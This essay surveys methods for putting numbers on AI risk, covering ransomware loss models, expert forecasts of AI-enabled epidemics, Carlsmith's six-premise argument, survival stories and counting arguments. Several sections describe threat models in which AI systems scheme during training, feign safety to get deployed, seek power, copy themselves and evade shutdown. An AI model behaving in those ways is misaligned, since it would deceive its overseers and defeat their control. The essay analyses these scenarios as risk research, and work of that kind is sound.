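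Anthropic gives numbers for at least one danger, that of a well-resourced group developing a new kind of biological or chemical weapon. It estimates a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given group tries, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. With ten such groups, the total would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range of overall estimates that thezvi reports from Anthropic's document.

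At the top of this range, the yearly chance is about 0.2 percent. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. It also notes that a 1 percent yearly chance of another event as bad as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. By the same reasoning, a 0.2 percent chance of something ten times worse would mean twice as much. The expected damage added by Anthropic's models may be far smaller, but a low-probability danger can still be one of the most expensive risks in the world. Anthropic rates the risk from its models in this area as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and a reader who saw only that word would not learn how large the expected damage could be.

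A company that can't defend a precise figure could still define its terms, for example by using "very low" only for a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000. It could also state in advance what would change the rating. Anthropic's April update has a section on observations that could change its rating, and thezvi wants firmer commitments of this kind. Anthropic wrote that it would invest in better defences against planted weaknesses in code "if required". Outsiders could hold the company to this only if it also specified what finding would require those defences and how soon it would act.

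## Quantified risk models and expert forecasts

Replacing a rating such as "very low" with a number requires a quantified risk model, which breaks a route to harm into parts, estimates each part and combines the estimates. Test scores alone don't provide these estimates. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), no cybersecurity benchmark links its scores to concrete threats, such as whether a model could carry out ransomware attacks by itself. Because there is so little data on AI-assisted attacks, modellers mostly ask experts to supply that link. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert estimates when it assesses the risks of power plants.

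### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The non-profit SaferAI has applied this approach to hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, each with a particular kind of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they estimate

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

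To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divide it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They estimate the chance of completing each step, given that the attacker completed the one before, and multiply these chances together. These baseline estimates describe attackers for whom AI makes no real difference.

The model uses two benchmarks to represent the AI's ability. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an AI must find, exploit or fix. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain level. For example, an expert might think such an AI would raise a step's chance of success from 50 to 60 percent. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the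 true value lay between the two.

A computer then draws a random value for each factor from one expert's estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible losses. The average loss can be well above the most likely one, because a quantity can often exceed expectations by more than it can fall short of them. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model uses a curve with a mean of (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If there are between 1 and 40 attackers, and 10 is the most likely number, the mean is 13.5.

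### A ransomware model in numbers

In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people steal a company's data, lock the originals and demand a ransom. They target companies with 75 to 250 employees and get in through known software flaws that the companies haven't fixed.

Murray and colleagues start from about 700 ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks with software that other criminals supply. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups, that 40 percent of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of that subset both steal and lock data, and that 29 percent of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten, with a range of 1 to 40. They estimate that each group makes 200 attempts a year, after three rough calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. A successful attack costs the victim an average of about $650,000 in recovery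 and $165,000 in ransom. The ransom figure is averaged over all victims, about 30 percent of whom pay, with a mean payment of about $550,000.

The most likely values for the main factors are:

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
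| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining higher access rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance of reaching other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Chance of locking the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of completing four easier steps | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |

Without AI, the chance of completing every step is 6.4 percent. Ten groups therefore succeed in about 128 of their 2,000 attempts and cause $102 million of damage a year. The same calculation for the other two columns gives about $250 million with the best AI of October 2025 and $550 million with an AI that solves every task. More than half of the increase from $102 million to $250 million comes from the higher chance of success. Models have since become much better at hacking, so the middle column is out of date.

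The simulation gives different totals. The most common result is $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025, with a 90 percent range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI that solves every task, the most common result is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $102 million baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so the small gap between them does not show that AI made no difference. When several uncertain factors are multiplied, the most common result can be far below the product of their most likely values.

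### How far to trust the ransomware figures

The two AI columns are based on estimates from five security specialists played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers simulated the specialists because human experts were scarce and each had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario. They also asked nine human experts about this scenario, and the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The choice of experts can therefore affect the estimated risk more than the difference between the AI of October 2025 and one that solves every task.

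Some of the links between benchmarks and attacks are also weak. The risk model uses Cybench to predict whether AI would help criminals extract a ransom, partly because some of Cybench's puzzles involve encryption, but skill at encryption has little to do with persuading a victim to pay. The risk model also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve, so its figures are closer to the risk from an AI without safeguards than from a product with working filters.

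In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers were given the AI available in October 2025. The simulated experts thought AI tools might cause skilled attackers some trouble, but part of the fall came from the experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

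Murray and colleagues advise against using their model's exact numbers for decisions. The model is more useful for comparing defences. If better backups halved the chance of attackers locking the data, the expected loss would fall by half whether there were 10 criminal groups or 100. A company could compare this with a measure that cut break-ins by a quarter, even if the estimated number of groups was badly wrong. It would need a reliable estimate of the total loss only to decide whether either measure was worth the money.

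### The forecast of human-caused epidemics

Researchers can also skip the steps and ask experts directly for the probability of harm. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

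The median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The researchers then asked how this estimate would change if AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5 percent on the assumption that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at finding faults in laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

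The study also covered safeguards, but under a different condition. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. That fell to 0.4 percent if developers also had to keep the most advanced models' weights private and guard against attempts to get around their safety training, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The 0.4 percent is comparable with the 1.25 percent, but not with the 1.5 percent, which was the estimate for the virology test.

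### What a conditional forecast settles

A conditional forecast includes the risk that would follow if AI reached a given capability, which a capability claim alone does not. It also separates disagreement about when AI will reach that capability from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. Someone who expects AI to match the virologists next month and someone who expects it in 2040 can both put the risk at 1.5 percent if it does. Anyone can later check whether the condition was met.

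But the forecast combines all the linking premises into one number. One expert might say 1.5 percent because they expect more people to attempt an attack, and another because they expect the same few people to succeed more often. Their identical forecasts would hide a disagreement that matters for choosing safeguards. Forecasters may also infer broader AI progress from the condition. If AI matched the best virologists by early 2026, it would probably have improved at many other things too, so the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent doesn't measure the effect of that one ability.

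A forecaster who gives a 0.3 percent chance overall and a 1.5 percent chance if AI passes the test in time can think it at most 20 percent likely that AI will pass in time, since 20 percent of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who stood by the 1.5 percent figure should then have raised their overall estimate to about the same level.

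The institute ran another survey later in 2025, for the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory, and the median was still 0.3 percent. Different people answered, so no one necessarily contradicted an earlier forecast. The later question was also slightly broader, because it included outbreaks that did at least $1 trillion of damage. Still, a conditional forecast seems to be a poor guide to what experts will believe once the condition is met. Many of the later forecasters may not have heard about o3's result, or may have thought less of the test once a model had passed it.

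### How accurate the forecasters have been

Forecasters have made large errors about capability in both directions. Most participants in the epidemic study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, so their forecasts were at least five years too late. In the later survey, respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Adjusting every forecast towards faster progress would have reduced the first error and increased the second.

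Knowledge of the subject didn't guarantee a good forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median virologist expected 30 percent of the internet-only group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core laboratory tasks. Superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 percent, and the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. With only 17 virologists in the survey, the differences between the two sets of forecasters were not statistically significant, but they are a reason not to leave such forecasts to specialists alone.

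The 15 survey respondents who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.18 percent for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3 percent for all respondents. That difference is small relative to the overall disagreement, since a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more. This suggests that accuracy about capability explains little of the disagreement about outbreak risk, which probably has more to do with how many people would want to cause an outbreak.

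After learning the trial's result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates moved closer together. This is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the participants had also seen one another's forecasts and may simply have moved towards the group.

Nobody knows yet which estimates of harm are more accurate, and a 2028 without an epidemic would hardly help to settle it. Such a year has a 99.7 percent chance if the annual risk is 0.3 percent and a 98.5 percent chance if it is 1.5 percent, so it would barely favour the lower figure. Even 50 such years would favour it by less than two to one. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher figure by five to one.

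### A survey with much higher figures

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had three rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average estimate, at 21.5 percent.

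A yearly risk of 0.3 percent comes to only 1.5 percent over five years, but the surveys covered different outcomes. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars by some estimates, so an expert could expect a loss that large without expecting mass deaths. The study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the epidemic surveys report medians.

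The format may also have raised the estimates, because experts had to divide their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and may have been tempted to put at least a few percent on each. The estimates gave all 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with practical measures in place. These risks included harm to AI systems themselves, which the scale wasn't designed to measure and several experts found hard to rate.

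Combining the figures would also be a mistake because the categories overlap. A biological weapon made with AI, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 percent only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages, since whatever inflated one figure is likely to have inflated the others.

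### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Both a ransomware model and an epidemic forecast start with a harm somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with harms nobody has imagined. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that have only been imagined, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who looks only at past events gives the second and third groups no weight.

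Under one proposal, one team would regularly invent detailed catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, then the process would repeat. Each round would identify some events that nobody had previously imagined. The simplest version of the model assumes that catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each. A scenario with a 1 in 500 chance each year and an average loss of $50 billion would add $100 million to the expected yearly loss, even if nothing like it had ever happened.

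They follow the example of an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. This detail makes an estimate possible because an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected area.

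However, insurers in the exercise estimate what the bomb would cost, not how likely it is, so the exercise is a good precedent for estimating losses from an imagined event but a poor one for estimating probabilities. Detail can even make probabilities harder to estimate, because each added detail makes a story less probable but often makes it feel more believable. An underwriter who gave each of 100 vivid stories a 1 in 1,000 chance, because that seemed too small to argue about, would add nearly 10 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe.

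Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two teams independent. This should help, because people who have spent weeks on a scenario may struggle to call it nearly impossible. They also expect that requiring people to put a probability on implausible stories will reduce exaggerated fears, which seems right for stories whose steps someone can check. The proposal can reduce the number of unimagined events but can't show how many remain, so the total would still be incomplete.

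### The dispute over reliability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. They said a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar past events or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for extinction by AI, so they considered these estimates personal judgements expressed as numbers. They also doubted that a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions shows skill at predicting very rare events.

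A common rule for scoring forecasts sets the penalty at the square of the error. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it a 0.01 percent chance gets almost none. The two would score nearly the same in a tournament, but the hundredfold difference in risk might matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

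Ransomware risk is easier to model than extinction risk because attacks happen all the time, but the records are still poor. Criminals don't report their failures, and many victims keep quiet. Murray and colleagues found estimates of about $550,000 and $2.7 million for the average ransom payment. There is almost no data for checking models of AI catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with flood models, which insurers can test against records of past floods. Waiting for comparable data on AI catastrophes would defeat the models' purpose.

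They also report, from a workshop with 22 experts, that most current models treat their inputs as independent without good reason. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these dependencies quickly becomes difficult, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45. Adding detail can therefore make a model look more precise while making it less reliable. Any model also covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so its total risk estimate may be better understood as a lower bound.

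Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence when the estimators share assumptions. Righetti's model, in which the yearly risk of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1 percent, seems to support the epidemic study's rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, but Righetti co-authored that study. The study's participants also included people from AI-biosecurity workshops and biosecurity think tanks, who may worry about such attacks more than other biologists do. The problem is worse with simulated experts, because five personas played by one model are all based on the same training text. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI systems to judge the danger of AI systems.

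The main reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement. A regulator who rejects a $50 million safeguard against a $10 billion loss because of its cost has in effect assumed that the chance of the loss is below 0.5 percent, but nobody can question an estimate that the regulator never stated. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. A critic of their ransomware model can object to the assumption that 200 of the 700 affiliates are ten-person groups, change it and see what happens to the total, which would be impossible if the estimate were just "very low".

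This is a good argument for making estimates, but a weaker one for basing laws on them. A published figure can gain more authority than its authors claimed for it, especially once others quote it without the range. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. This approach is sensible where such policies exist, but someone still has to decide how wide the range should be. It also gives little guidance on expensive measures such as a long pause, which may be worthwhile at a risk of 1 percent and wasteful at 0.01 percent.

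Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and looking for conclusions that all of them support. Two models' estimates of the yearly damage might differ tenfold, but screening DNA orders could still prevent more damage in both models than another safeguard at the same price. A government could act on that ranking with some confidence. It would have much less reason to trust either model on whether the risk was below a legal limit, because a tenfold error could easily change the answer.

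## Arguments from possible to probable catastrophe

Arguments that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe usually start from something it could do or a goal it could have. To show that a catastrophe is probable, they also need premises about what people will build, what training will produce and whether anyone will intervene.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) assigns a probability to each step of such an argument. The argument is about whether, by 2070, what Carlsmith calls APS systems will cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. APS systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could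 gain from power over people.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | What is feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | What is tempting | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | What is difficult | 40% | 20.8% |
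| 4. Some deployed systems seek unintended power and do over $1 trillion of damage | What will happen | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | What will happen | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | How bad it is | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimates each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply the estimates: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

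The first three premises could all be true without anything terrible happening, because people might see the danger and decide not to build the systems. Only premises 4 and 5 are predictions of harm. Premise 4 also includes the claim that somebody deploys the systems, which isn't listed as a separate premise.

Carlsmith's 65 percent probability that APS systems would be feasible dates from 2021, and AI has advanced so quickly since then that many people would now choose a much higher figure. But certainty about feasibility alone would raise his total only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. Certainty about all of the first three premises would raise it to about 25 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is about what people and AI systems will do.

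Carlsmith explains these doubts. A system might pretend to be safe so that people deploy it, but that is a fairly specific behaviour, and testers will be looking for it. Smaller failures would probably come before one that caused $1 trillion in damage, giving people a chance to respond. Damage of that size is also only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, far short of the loss of all human power.

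In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Adding 10 percentage points to the probability of each of the first four premises and 5 to the fifth is enough to roughly double the original product, to about 11 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. So this argument supplies a probability, but it is one person's degree of belief, and someone who broadly agrees with the reasoning could easily reach a figure several times higher or lower.

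### Whether long chains push estimates down

One objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, is that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. People hesitate to call any premise more than, say, 90 percent likely. Multiplying ten such probabilities gives at most 35 percent, and multiplying 20 gives at most about 12 percent, even if the event is almost certain.

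It is also hard to imagine a world in which the earlier premises have already come true. By premise 5, AI systems have already done enormous damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. A reader who pictures today's world while estimating this premise will probably give it too low a probability.

The catastrophe might also happen even if one of the premises is false. For example, a system less advanced than the definition requires might still seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases and regards the 5 percent as a lower bound.

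As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the longer chain caused no bias, because Carlsmith was already used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep the numbers consistent. A better defence is that some events require many things to go wrong, which a forecaster who gives a single number may overlook. The objection is a good reason to check each premise for excessive caution, but by itself it doesn't show that 5 percent is too low.

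### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways, with reasons to doubt each:

- Technical plateau: AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard. But AI can speed up AI research, and even millions of merely human-level systems could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces.
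- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. But AI development is a race, and each competitor has a lot to gain by continuing.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. But almost any goal takes resources that people also need, and an AI might resist human attempts to control it.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But every safety measure sometimes fails, and small risks add up over time.

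Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with several imaginary forecasters. In this table, each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
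| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They consider the strong optimist unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, for example at least 5 percent. To keep the risk of destruction below 5 percent, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work if neither plateau occurred. The 5 percent figure isn't comparable with Carlsmith's, because it covers the next few thousand years and counts near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction.

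The doubts about each story are good reasons not to assume it is true, but they mostly show that it could fail. A forecaster still has to judge whether the chance of failure is 10 percent or 90 percent, and must make these judgements before multiplying the probabilities.

The case against oversight comes closest to giving a number. A 1 in 10,000 risk every year would add up to about 26 percent over 3,000 years, unless the annual risk fell quickly enough. Cappelen and colleagues accept that AI might also improve safety measures, but expect dangerous periods when new abilities outpace those measures.

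### Which outcome is the default

The philosopher Leonard Dung replied that an incomplete list of survival stories makes destruction look too likely. For example, many superhuman AI systems that no human controls might each stop the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight. Dung answers that this scenario lowers the estimated probability of destruction only if the forecaster thought of it when choosing a number for oversight. Adding a fifth story called "anything else" doesn't help much, because nobody can say how likely unimagined scenarios are.

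Dung therefore treats estimates from survival stories as upper bounds and estimates like Carlsmith's, which may omit routes to catastrophe, as lower bounds. The two methods can give very different results. In an invented example, Mei assigns a 10 percent chance to the routes to catastrophe on her list, 60 percent to the routes to survival, and 30 percent to futures on neither list. The risk is 10 percent if she adds up the routes to catastrophe and assumes the unlisted futures turn out well, but 40 percent if she adds up the routes to survival and assumes the unlisted futures turn out badly.

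Mei's beliefs about the listed futures are the same in both calculations, so the results differ only because she makes different assumptions about the rest. Cappelen and colleagues write that their approach puts the burden of proof on people sceptical of the risk. That rule may be useful in a debate, but Mei can't use it to work out how much of the 30 percent is dangerous. She would do better to report a range of 10 to 40 percent and try to describe more of the unlisted futures.

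Even this range depends on the estimates for the listed routes. If Carlsmith's premises are less likely than he thinks, 5 percent is not a lower bound. The upper bound can fail too. Kate Vredenburgh objects that reaching one of the survival stories may not end the danger, because some risks build up gradually, as they do before a financial crisis. Even if AI never becomes superhuman, it might make banks, governments and armies so fragile and interdependent that one shock brings them all down. The moderate optimist gives humanity a 94 percent chance of survival. If a tenth of those futures later collapsed in this way, the risk of destruction would be about 16 percent instead of 6.

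### Counting arguments

Some writers argue that catastrophe is likely because dangerous goals far outnumber safe ones. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a strong view of this kind. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises it as the claim that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. The post objects that this theory makes no testable predictions.

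In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) examine a more precise version of the argument, from a later report by Carlsmith. It concerns schemers, which are models that behave well during training so that they can pursue their own aims later. According to the argument, a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now would help it achieve that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore score well, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

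That last step needs a premise about how training selects among the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, includes it as a condition: there must be no good reason to think that training strongly favours safe goals. Suppose D dangerous goals and S safe ones would all produce high scores, and training is w times as likely to produce any particular safe goal as any particular dangerous one. Then

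P(dangerous goal) = D ÷ (D + w × S).

With 1,000 dangerous goals for every safe one, the probability is 99.9 percent if w is 1, 50 percent if w is 1,000, and 0.1 percent if w is a million. The count alone doesn't determine which of these is right.

Belrose and Pope argue that similar reasoning has already failed. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers. The number of ways to answer every sum while getting those 992 right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways give wrong answers to most of the other sums. Such networks nevertheless learn to add, whereas a counting argument would imply that they memorise their examples and fail on new ones. Other researchers deliberately produced networks that did well on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, so bad solutions do exist, but ordinary training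 tends to avoid them.

They also attack the principle of indifference, the rule that all possibilities are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some, because its result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who lists only "scheming" and "not scheming" would get a 50 percent probability of scheming, whereas someone who lists every possible goal might get 99.9 percent.

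The comparison with addition is a strong objection to an unweighted count, but defenders replied in the comments that a count can give more weight to simpler solutions. Such a count correctly predicts that networks learn to add, and it might still favour dangerous goals if some of those are simple. The defenders also pointed out that a schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so good training results can't rule out scheming.

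Carlsmith had called the preferred version of the argument "hazy" and claimed only that scheming deserves substantial weight. In reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith compared training to Bob's choice of restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, we should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change our minds much, but evidence that he loves Mexican food should. Carlsmith accepted that good evidence about what training favours could likewise outweigh the number of possibilities, but asked what property networks that learn to add have that schemers lack.

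This seems a fair defence of taking scheming seriously, but it doesn't give a probability. A strict count would put the chance that Bob ate Chinese food at 91 percent, and Carlsmith didn't claim that much precision even in that example. Belrose and Pope have a similar problem when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't show that it's nearly impossible. Their low estimate therefore depends on the evidence in their brief discussion of what training favours, such as functions whose outputs don't change sharply in response to small cues.

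### Gaps in the basic case

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reduces the usual argument to three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be disastrous for humans, and the systems will then probably take control of the future. Grace finds about 15 gaps in the argument.

Some objections concern the first step, the claim that AI will pursue goals. A household robot could follow a huge number of if-then rules without ever looking for new ways to keep the house tidy, and customers might prefer a machine that predictable. Economic pressure may push AI towards pursuing goals, but nobody has measured how strong that pressure is or how much would be dangerous. The best reply is that planning is useful for many jobs. Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to want AI workers that promote the company's success over long periods,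 often at a competitor's expense. The spread of AI agents since 2022 supports this, although an agent can plan well and still have modest goals.

An AI system's goals also don't have to match ours exactly. People disagree about values and mostly live together peacefully. Grace notes that AI learned from examples to generate realistic faces, including essential features such as noses, and might learn human values about as accurately. A system might also care only about the near future and so have little reason to seek power, just as a chess player who wants to win the current game has no reason to acquire wealth first. But a system can learn what people value without caring about it. Carlsmith points out that a program designed to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned what people mean by "good".

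The third group of gaps is about whether AI could overpower humanity. Humans owe much of their power to shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with a genius like John von Neumann working on it. People with good AI tools might nearly keep up with independent AI systems, and could refuse to give those systems money or legal rights. For most goals, taking over the world would also take far too much effort to be a sensible first step. The strongest counterargument is that AI systems could cooperate too. Millions of human-level systems working together wouldn't need to be geniuses to overpower humanity, and Grace's own guess is that AI would be better than people at coordinating and absorbing knowledge.

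Grace also applies the three steps to corporations. They pursue goals, those goals differ from most people's, and they can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. Carlsmith mentions that corporations differ in depending on human abilities and values. Grace anticipates this reply and objects that the basic argument should then include whatever makes AI different. Grace is right, and this is a reason to prefer a longer argument like Carlsmith's, which at least estimates how hard it will be to build systems that don't seek power.

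Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. The list of gaps supports that conclusion well, but it can't show that the risk is low, because each gap is only a way catastrophe might fail to happen. With 15 independent gaps, the chance that at least one would prevent catastrophe is 79 percent if each has a 10 percent chance of doing so, but only 14 percent if each has a 1 percent chance.

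### Checkpoints

In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that people would have several chances to intervene before AI could cause extinction. AI depends on humans for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. People could reconsider at each major step towards such an economy. Governments would also have to decide whether to let AI control weapons of mass destruction.

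Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the argument in steps. AI can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and people have an opportunity to intervene at each one, so humanity is able to prevent the catastrophe. This conclusion is a capability claim about humanity. Inferring that people probably will prevent it requires further premises about whether they will notice the danger, agree on it and act in time.

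The best reply distinguishes early checkpoints from late ones. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off. The most promising checkpoint is therefore the decision whether to build such a system. But developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and competition gives them a reason to play down the risk. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Anthropic's six-week training delay in 2026 shows that a company will sometimes slow down alone, but not that its competitors will follow.

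Much of this reply is also about what AI could do. It shows that people can't count on the late checkpoints, but not how often those checkpoints would fail. It assumes a system far better than humans at nearly everything, so it is less convincing for weaker systems, which might make mistakes that people notice.

The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they would fail together. If people had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the danger at each of five checkpoints, they would fail at all five about 3 percent of the time. If the failures shared a cause, such as fear of falling behind a rival, the chance of failing at all five could be as high as 50 percent.

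Richards and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but give no figure. They compare worrying about it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss, however improbable, outweighs everything else. This is a good objection to anyone who argues from the mere possibility of extinction, but not to someone who thinks the chance is 5 percent.

Carlsmith gives a 60 percent chance that AI systems which have already done $1 trillion of damage would not go on to disempower humanity. This is partly because serious AI failures might lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, just as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors. Someone with more confidence in such responses could raise the 60 percent to 90, which would cut Carlsmith's overall estimate from about 5 percent to 1.3 percent.
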